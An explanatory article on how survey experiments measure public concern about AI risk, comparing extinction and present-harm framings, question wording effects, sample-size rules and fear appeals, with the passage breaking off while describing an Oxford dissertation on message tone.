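# How message framing and attacks on AI companies affect public concern about AI risk

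## What public concern about AI risk is and how message effects are measured

Public concern about AI risk is the worry people report about harm from artificial intelligence (AI), both from systems already in use and from more capable ones that companies may build. Campaign groups, AI companies and politicians try to raise or calm this worry with messages that vary in the danger they describe, such as human extinction or job losses, and in whether their tone is alarmed or neutral. Some messages cite the warnings that heads of AI companies have given about their own products, while others blame them for the danger. Researchers test how these choices affect public opinion, mostly through experiments in online surveys.

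A message's *frame* is the set of aspects of an issue that it stresses, and the frame can change how people judge the issue. A message about AI may stress *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It may instead stress *present harm*, the damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as bias, fraud, job loss or harm to children.

Studies of these messages mostly measure one of three outcomes. *Concern* is how worried a person says they are about AI or a particular AI danger. *Salience* is how important a person thinks AI is compared with other public issues. *Policy support* is agreement with a stated measure, such as mandatory safety tests or a ban. A message that raises one may leave the others unchanged. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys, similarly distinguishes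 what people think about a subject from how they feel about it, and notes that neither translates directly into what they do. Most of the survey questions in its database cover only what people think.

### Concern, salience and policy support in 2026

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew treats the results as one trend, but the comparison with 2021 needs some care because that year's question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). In an October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser also includes, 17% called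 AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the September poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing them.

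Salience is much lower. AI ranks 29th out of 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democratic campaigns. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. AI ranks far higher on a list of fears. A Greek news report, Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, describes Chapman University's April 2026 survey of 1,221 adults, in which AI harming politics ranked third among Americans' fears and AI harming the economy ranked seventh. About half of respondents were afraid or very afraid of each. The two rankings use different lists, so the places are not strictly comparable, but the same split appears within a single poll. Butler's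 *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living* describes a July 2026 Marquette Law School survey in which inflation was the top issue, while more than 70% of respondents said that the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits.

Concern and salience have also changed at different times. Pew Research Center found that concern among Americans aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years after 2021. But over the past year, AI gained more importance than any other issue Blue Rose Research tracks. The two pollsters used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the public can come to see AI as more pressing without becoming much more worried about it.

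People also worry more about society than about themselves. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 people in the US in October 2025. It found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. There is a similar gap for jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

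Support for regulation is higher than any of these figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, while 9% were opposed. About 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

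Such high starting levels limit what a message can add. If 86% of people already support safety standards, even a perfect argument for them can win over only the other 14% at most, and some of those people will be firm opponents. An argument against the standards could persuade far more people. Other outcomes leave more room for change. The 35% who are "somewhat concerned" about human survival could become very concerned, and AI could rise in the public's ranking of issues. A message could also change which policy people prefer. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. An experiment that measures only general concern or general support for regulation may therefore miss effects that matter politically.

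### How question wording changes the figures

A survey question is also a frame, because it selects which aspects of AI respondents judge. In Blue Rose Research's deck, when people were asked how optimistic or pessimistic they were about the long-term impact of AI "on society as a whole", 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When they were asked whether they were "generally speaking" optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. A campaigner could accurately quote the first result and a company the second.

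The answer options are a likelier cause of the gap than timing or sampling. Although the deck includes surveys from March 2026, both of these questions appear on one slide with a single source line, which cites 8,559 people from online panels on 22–25 January 2026. On the society question, 29% were not sure, and the published answers add up to only 86%, so the slide omits some other response given by 14%. In all, 43% took neither side, compared with 15% on the development question. Optimism was 26 points higher there, while pessimism was only two points higher.

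The same pattern appears between polling organisations. Pew's question includes a middle answer, and 9% of respondents choose the positive one. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, without a middle answer, and 34% say more good. The negative shares are nearly identical, at 52% and 53%. The questions differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that the negative share is more stable and that the positive share depends heavily on whether a middle answer is offered. Roser compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one.

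In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", the figure was 56%. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so concern about it should not be more common than concern about job loss in general. Naming a vivid cause apparently made respondents think of the danger.

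The gap between the parties also varies from poll to poll. On Pew's question, Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a difference of seven points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a difference of 24 points. This may partly reflect timing, since Pew asked in June and YouGov in September. It may also reflect recruitment, since Pew recruits its panel at random, mostly by post, while YouGov relies on people who sign up. Roser excluded all polls with self-selected respondents, arguing that they can give badly misleading results.

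Clearer Thinking's study asked about specific dangers. Participants rated 16 of them from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). In order of average concern, they were:

1. misinformation, including deepfakes
2. scams and manipulation of individuals
3. authoritarian control
4. loss of jobs
5. concentration of power
6. autonomous weapons
7. handing more and more control to AI
8. ideological bias
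9. plagiarism of human work
10. bias and discrimination
11. inequality
12. people using AI secretly
13. superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities)
14. low-quality AI content
15. relationships with AI
16. suffering of AI systems themselves

The top three risks scored clearly higher than the bottom 12, but many risks ranked next to each other scored too closely to separate. Every risk except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", including superintelligence, which ranked 13th. People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two items was 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that much of what people say about any single risk reflects a general attitude to AI. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and the list omitted some risks that have since become prominent,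 such as the effects of data centres on local communities.

### How a survey experiment works

Polls can describe opinion at a given moment, but they cannot show that a message changed it. People who have seen many warnings about AI may be more worried because of the warnings, or they may have sought them out because they were already worried. A *survey experiment* deals with this problem by randomly assigning people to different messages, or to none, and comparing their later answers.

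Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a short text about extinction raises concern. She recruits 800 people, and a computer randomly assigns half to read the text and half to a *control group*, which reads nothing or something unrelated. With 400 people in each group, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics, earlier worry and unmeasured traits. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how worried they are on a scale from 0 to 100. If the readers average 65 and the control group averages 60, the *difference in means* is 5 points, which is the estimated effect of the text.

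Chance leaves some differences between the two groups, so the estimate comes with a *confidence interval*. Its width depends on the number of people and on the *standard deviation*, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. With 400 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the 5-point estimate, from 1.5 to 8.5. If the researcher repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means the data are consistent with no effect, but it does not show that the effect is zero.

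Clearer Thinking's study included an experiment of this kind. Travis M. randomly assigned 200 participants to read a short definition of each danger and 203 to read the same definition plus a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. If the standard deviation was 0.9 points, which is plausible, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.32, which would rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is therefore somewhat too strong. The experiment also tested only the effect of extra detail, because every participant read at least a definition of each danger. As one possible explanation for the result, Travis M. suggests that many participants were already too concerned for the descriptions to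 add much.

Asking readers whether a text changed their minds is simpler, but it makes texts look much more persuasive. Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI safety, had 100 people in the US each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes, and asked how it had affected their concern. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. Twenty of the 100 readers were his friends and family, and there was no control group. Even with strangers, the question would be a weak measure. It prompts people to report a change, and they may say "more concerned" because they agree with the text, can guess what the author hopes to hear, or misremember what they thought before.

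Wilson's pilot randomly assigned readers to the four texts, so it could compare the texts with each other. A story about gradual loss of control scored highest and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.179, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time). Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that reading moderately affected concern. This statistic describes how much the four texts differed from each other, but it doesn't measure how much reading any of them changed people's concern.

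Dial tests have a similar weakness. Members of a focus group turn a dial up or down while they watch a video or speech, and the organisers see which passages please or annoy them. The research firm Engagious has used the method on messages about AI. It helps with editing because it picks out single phrases, but people can like a sentence without changing their opinion, and a small group with no control group cannot show whether the message changed opinions.

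### How many people an experiment needs

Many message experiments are too small for the effects they look for. A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest true difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. The rule assumes a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. The number 16 follows from these two choices. The standard error, which is the typical chance variation in the estimated difference, is σ√(2/n). An estimated difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than this threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and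 solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which researchers round up to 16σ²/δ².

With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a difference of 5 points requires 16 × 625 / 25 = 400 people per group. Detecting a difference of 2 points requires 2,500, since halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample required. Yes-or-no questions require even larger samples because the standard deviation is 50 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, so detecting a 5-point change in support for a law requires 1,600 people per group.

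This matters most for comparisons between frames. If a warning about extinction raises concern by 5 points and a warning about jobs raises it by 3, a study with 400 people per group has a good chance of detecting the extinction warning's effect, but it would need 2,500 per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the two warnings. A small study that finds no difference between two messages is therefore only weak evidence that the choice between them is unimportant.

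Two randomised experiments on attitudes to international cooperation over AI were too small to reliably detect anything but very large effects. The first, with 39 participants, asked people a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. The second, with 40 participants, asked people to imagine being US president and decide whether to authorise a military strike on China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed support for cooperation. But with about 20 people per group, the rule gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of δ = 4σ/√20, or roughly 0.9 standard deviations. That would be 22 points on the 100-point scale above.

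High starting agreement made increases even harder to detect. Agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI already averaged above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the average could rise by less than one point. If the standard deviation was 1.2, the smallest change the experiments could reliably detect was about 1.1 points, which is larger than any increase the scale allowed.

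## Which danger the message describes

Campaigners can argue for the same AI law by warning of extinction, lost jobs, biased decisions or harm to children, and they disagree about which warning to use. Some critics believe that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Some people who do fear extinction believe that such talk fails to engage the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The experiments give each view only partial support, in part because they measure different things.

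### How emphasis framing works

Choosing which danger to stress is a case of *emphasis framing*. Even if the message tells people nothing new, it makes some considerations easier to recall, and people then judge the whole subject largely by what comes to mind. Someone who already knows that AI can help doctors and replace workers may judge it more harshly after reading about the workers, because she is thinking of them when asked for her opinion.

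Political psychologists often write such a judgement as a weighted sum:

A = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here A is a person's overall judgement of AI, each v is how good or bad they think AI is in one respect, and each w is the weight they currently give that respect. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a woman rates AI at +4 for medicine, −2 for jobs and −5 for the risk of extinction, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Her judgement is 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = +1.3. If a message about extinction shifts the weights to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, her judgement falls to 1.6 − 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.8. She now thinks AI is bad on balance, although none of her ratings has changed.

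A message can also change the ratings themselves, for instance by persuading her that extinction is more likely than she thought. Whether a message changes weights or ratings matters for the dispute over extinction messages. If she gives extinction more weight, she must give something else less, but she can rate the danger of extinction higher without rating any other danger lower.

### An early study of extinction messages

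In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis tested news items about AI causing human extinction for Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of such threats. According to a summary of *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, she ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings and a 500-word explanation from the news site Vox. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

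Like Wilson's pilot, the study had no control group, so the rise may overstate the effect. Georgiadis also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. This measure counts only increases, so even random changes in people's answers would raise it.

The results are now mostly of historical interest. One of the researchers said in an online discussion of the study that, before seeing the material, over 90% of participants had not named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. People in 2026 have heard far more about the danger, and most respondents to the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about it, although the poll question explicitly mentioned it.

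### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged attention to the risks of today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that defends discussion of existential risk, quotes the editorial. The view that such talk distracts from present harm became known as the distraction hypothesis. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from present harm. The paper replies that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction, and that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harm.

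In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on individuals in three online experiments. The experiments, all run in 2024, included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant was randomly assigned to see five headlines with short opening texts on one topic (existential risk, present harm or AI's benefits) or, in the control group, no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

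Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated AI's *capability* to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately about *likelihood* within ten years and *impact* if the outcome occurred. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

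| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing present harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability of causing present harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
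| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

The p-values include a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would come out significant by chance.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest, at 6–7% of the range of the five-point scale. Ratings of present harm did not consistently fall, and in February people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harm. This fits the Clearer Thinking survey, where people who worried about one AI risk tended to worry about the others.

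The main contrary evidence comes from the May experiment, where participants who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harm 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after correction. The larger June experiment did not find this drop. Its uncorrected p-value was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among the people surveyed in June. The experiments differed, however, in that half of the May participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May but all of them in June.

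These experiments measured beliefs about AI, which are related to concern but not the same. They also used ratings, and people can rate one danger higher without rating another lower. Rankings would test distraction better, because one danger can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in their first two experiments, but their main results cover only the ratings. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

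Talk of extinction could also change how officials, journalists and funders spend their limited time and money, even if ordinary readers go on worrying about bias and fraud. No survey of the public can test this version of the distraction hypothesis. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

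Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harm than a catastrophe, and that present harm was more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the existential outcomes literally, since few present harms compare with extinction. Both ratings may already have been near the top of the scale, or people may have been expressing a general attitude to AI more than comparing outcomes.

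### Long articles about risks and benefits

A full article might affect readers more than a headline. In May 2024, researchers in the US tested full articles with 3,165 people, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group also read a mock news article about AI's benefits (426 words), another read a matching article about its risks (405 words), and the third read only the definition. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for example, the article on benefits described personalised lessons, while the one on risks warned that students might never learn to write well.

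On scales from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered readers' ratings of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. When asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, readers of the risk article moved 0.67 points towards the risks and readers of the benefit article moved 0.24 towards the benefits. The published text gives the same two figures for support for AI's further development, so one pair may be a copying error.

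Support for regulation changed much less than views of AI did. The article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on their view of AI. The article on benefits had no significant effect on the importance they gave to regulation. Support for regulation was already high, which may explain part of the difference.

The true effects may be smaller than these. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group because it had no article to read. They ended up with 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If the three groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned to an article are missing from the results, and those who remained may have been more attentive or more interested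 in AI than the control group.

The experiment also can't show which danger caused the effect, because the article on risks combined several. In an older experiment, people saw an image and a single sentence saying that AI could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Afterward, 55% of them supported AI development, compared with 58% of people who saw no such message. The article on risks had a far larger effect, but it was also much longer and had different content, so the comparison doesn't establish that everyday dangers are more persuasive than extinction.

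### Explaining AI as software

Some advocates want to reduce fear of extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from a US think tank that tests messages for non-profit groups, recommends that advocates define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it has no awareness or consciousness. This is meant to push existential fears into the background so that people can think about biased data and the humans who build and use AI. The institute followed the guide with a toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

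The evidence that this definition calms existential fears comes from interviews and focus groups. Participants who had said that AI could "take over" seemed reassured when they read that it was not conscious. The focus groups had 36 members in all and no control group. FrameWorks Institute also ran three large survey experiments, but it asked participants about bias, regulation, trust in government and companies, and misconceptions about AI, not about extinction or takeover. None of the messages warned of extinction, so the experiments can't show whether talk of extinction reduces concern about bias.

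The institute's experiment shows that explanations can correct specific beliefs about AI. It randomly assigned 7,867 US adults to one of 32 messages or to a control group that read nothing. A message comparing AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4% compared with the control group, and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by a similar amount. Comparing AI to an echo worked better when the message also mentioned that powerful people control AI. Two messages about the people who choose the data and check the results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%.

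These results need a larger follow-up. Each message had only about 225 readers, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.27 standard deviations. Comparing 32 messages with a control group on five sets of questions gives 160 tests, about eight of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no message had any effect. FrameWorks Institute describes no correction for this, and some of the effects it charts in support of its advice are significant only at the 10% level. All of those charts show changes in understanding, none in policy support. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so many respondents answered before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

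Researchers who warn about loss of control worry that a capable system could pursue the wrong goal, which it could do without any awareness. Most don't claim that AI will become conscious, so the definition may calm people by correcting a belief that the warning doesn't depend on.

### Which messages people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 people in the US on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

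The survey used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person answered 15 such questions and so saw a typical message three or four times. The simplest way to score a message is

s = (B − W)/N

where B is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, W the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and N the number of times it appeared. A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores zero.

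Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

MaxDiff makes people pick the best and worst message in each question, which separates messages that would all get high marks on an ordinary scale. This also makes the scores purely relative. They average zero however persuasive the messages are, and some message has to come last. Suppose 25% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 22% after reading about extinction. If most respondents sensed that small difference, extinction would score far below jobs even though it worked nearly as well.

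The survey randomized which messages appeared together, so no message was systematically compared with stronger or weaker ones. But it did not randomly assign people to different messages. Everyone saw messages from across the themes, and there was no control group, so the results can't show that any message raised concern or changed policy support. The survey also relied on people to predict what would make them act, and they may be poor judges of that.

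The sample is large enough to rank these 18 messages fairly precisely, but three messages are weak evidence about a whole theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so badly that the theme's average rises to zero without it. A better-written message about extinction might change that theme's result too.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last "across all demographics". The survey also gives clearer evidence for jobs as a theme than for jobs as a way to prompt political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

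The authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the policy think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks. They have a professional interest in showing that a well-designed campaign can mobilise people. They think experts' arguments that AI poses an existential risk are sound, and want to build support for rules against that risk by starting with more familiar dangers.

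### Why extinction might rank last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. They acknowledge that they drew these from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. Their results still give some indication of how well each explanation fits.

Terror management theory doesn't seem to explain these results well. It holds that people avoid thoughts of death, so reminders of it make them defensive, and they dismiss the message and keep their existing views. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better than those about inequality or mental health. Children, the second most compelling theme, made focus groups think of teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe also made people take the danger more seriously, not dismiss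 it. People may still accept such a message and then avoid thinking about it, but the survey offers no evidence of that.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They point out that viewers knew of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that the lack of a precedent, not the mention of death, limits the effect of AI messages.

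Another proposed cause is that people underestimate exponential growth. Someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace will find it hard to believe in a sudden jump to systems beyond human control. This may well weaken detailed forecasts, but the message test didn't vary how much a text depended on rapid growth. A short warning can state the danger without describing growth, and messages about inequality and mental health scored low although those dangers don't depend on it. Writers can also make rapid growth easy to picture without calculation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests describing AI systems that earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of them.

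The explanation that best fits the results is that people respond to messages they can connect with their own lives. It explains why messages about jobs and children scored well, but it doesn't explain some other results. People without children ranked messages about children second. Those aged 65 and over, many of them retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs. In the Clearer Thinking survey, far more people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. People may therefore need a danger they can picture happening to someone, whether or not it could happen to them. This is consistent with the forum post's advice to tell vivid stories that show how the risk affects people.

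A simpler explanation is that people find extinction less likely than present harm, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, and it makes sense for people to put more effort into the danger they consider more likely. Timing may also matter. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and the cost of living made jobs a stronger theme in October 2025.

They also cite Google searches, which rose sharply for "AI suicide" after news of a teenager's death in August 2025 but stayed very low for "AI extinction". The comparison shows that a specific death attracts more curiosity than a general warning, but it is weak evidence of how worried people are. Searches follow the news closely, and someone worried about extinction has little reason to type "AI extinction" into Google.

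### Believing a danger and acting on it

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction messages work, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that they rank last. Both findings can be right because the studies asked people different questions.

| Study | What it compared | What people answered |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | The same people before and after an article or video | How probable extinction is, and what could cause it |
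| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, one without headlines | How capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is and how much it matters |
| Risk and benefit articles | Random groups, one with only a definition | How good or bad AI's effects are, and how important regulation is |
| FrameWorks Institute | Random groups, one without a message | How AI works, whether it is biased and what government should do |
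| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages against each other | Which message would make them most likely to act |

A person can read about extinction, decide it is more likely than she thought, and still sign the petition about jobs. Her estimate may have risen only from very low to fairly low. She may also think a petition could protect workers but doubt that it could stop a superintelligent machine.

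The best message therefore depends on the campaign's goal. A campaign that wants to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe has to describe one, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that doing so weakens belief in present harm little or not at all. Messages about jobs and children are probably better for collecting signatures, although the only evidence for this is people's own predictions.

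Campaigners whose main fear is extinction face a harder choice, because people won over by a message about one danger may not support laws against another. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that support can carry over. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which would also help to prevent catastrophes. They admit that a campaign might instead end with age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. Concern about jobs might similarly lead to retraining schemes.

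Hoes and Gilardi's public data could help settle part of this. In their early experiments, they also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May 2024 they asked about AI policies. The published results leave these answers out, but anyone could use the data to check whether people who saw headlines about extinction were more or less willing to sign than people who saw headlines about present harm.

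## Fear, hope and wording

A message can warn only that AI could escape human control, or it can add that researchers and governments are working to prevent this. A common objection to the first, more frightening version is that fear paralyses people. Psychologists have tested this idea for more than sixty years, mostly with health warnings, and two experiments now provide some evidence about AI.

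### How fear leads to action or avoidance

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte set out a leading theory of fear appeals, the *extended parallel process model*. In her model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements.

A person who receives a warning first judges how bad the harm would be (*severity*) and how likely it is to happen to them (*susceptibility*). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended response would work (*response efficacy*) and whether they are able to carry it out (*self-efficacy*).

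A reader frightened by a message acts to reduce the danger if she believes that a response would work and that she can carry it out. Otherwise, she reduces only her fear, by no longer reading, telling herself that the danger is exaggerated or dismissing whoever warned her. Frightening language can therefore strengthen a message that offers a workable response but weaken one that offers none.

A bare warning that AI could kill everyone conveys only a threat. The writer might add efficacy by explaining that governments can require independent tests before a company releases a system, and that calling a representative takes five minutes. Efficacy is probably harder to convey convincingly for AI than for health, because a smoker can lower her own risk by quitting, while someone who fears AI depends on governments, companies and many other citizens to act.

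### What fear does in warnings on other subjects

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. People who received a fear appeal moved further towards its recommendation than comparison groups who saw less frightening content. Across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the average difference was 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be about 7 points.

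As Witte's model predicts, fear appeals had a larger average effect when they included a statement about efficacy (0.43 standard deviations) than when they did not (0.21). But the stricter prediction, that fear without efficacy does harm, did not hold on average. Messages with and without efficacy statements came mostly from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment, which is in the dataset, compared them directly. Its fear appeal had no effect without efficacy information (−0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81).

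In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages persuaded people about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain level, more fear neither helps nor harms. This result is tentative because the interval is wide enough to include a fairly large gain or loss.

Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (−0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both severity and the audience's own risk clearly changed behaviour as well (0.24 to 0.63). Warnings about extinction usually stress severity but rarely the audience's own risk, so they may change attitudes more reliably than behaviour. Mentioning death made no consistent difference, which is another reason to doubt that terror management theory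 explains the low ranking of extinction messages.

The effect of fear appeals varies a lot between samples, and about 85% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The published figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.48 around the average of 0.29. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them would be below zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but some appeals probably do worse than a milder message for reasons no one has established.

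These results may not transfer fully to AI. About four in five samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society, where the average effect was 0.24 (0.02 to 0.45). Researchers also measured the effect on the same day in about four in five samples. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single act (0.43) than for a repeated one (0.21), which is encouraging for political campaigns because signing a petition is a single act.

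### Three articles about the same AI danger

Johanna tested the effect of tone in articles about AI for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because they got out of control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce the risks. The mixed article started with fear and moved on to hope.

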